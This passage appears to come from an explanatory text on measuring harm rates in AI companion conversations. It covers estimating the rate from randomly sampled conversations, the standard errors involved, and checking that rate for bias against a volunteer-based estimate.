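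After the test, the developer should also calculate the harm rate from the random places alone. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, is stricter and computes traffic rates only from the part of its sample drawn in proportion to traffic. In the example, the rate from the 3,000 random conversations has a standard error of about 0.10 points, and its difference from the volunteers' topic-adjusted rate has a standard error of about 0.11. This comparison would easily reveal a bias as large as the raw beta test's 0.57 points, but would probably miss the 0.08 points caused by leaving out role-play. If the two rates clearly disagree, the developer should report the one from the random places, with its wider interval.
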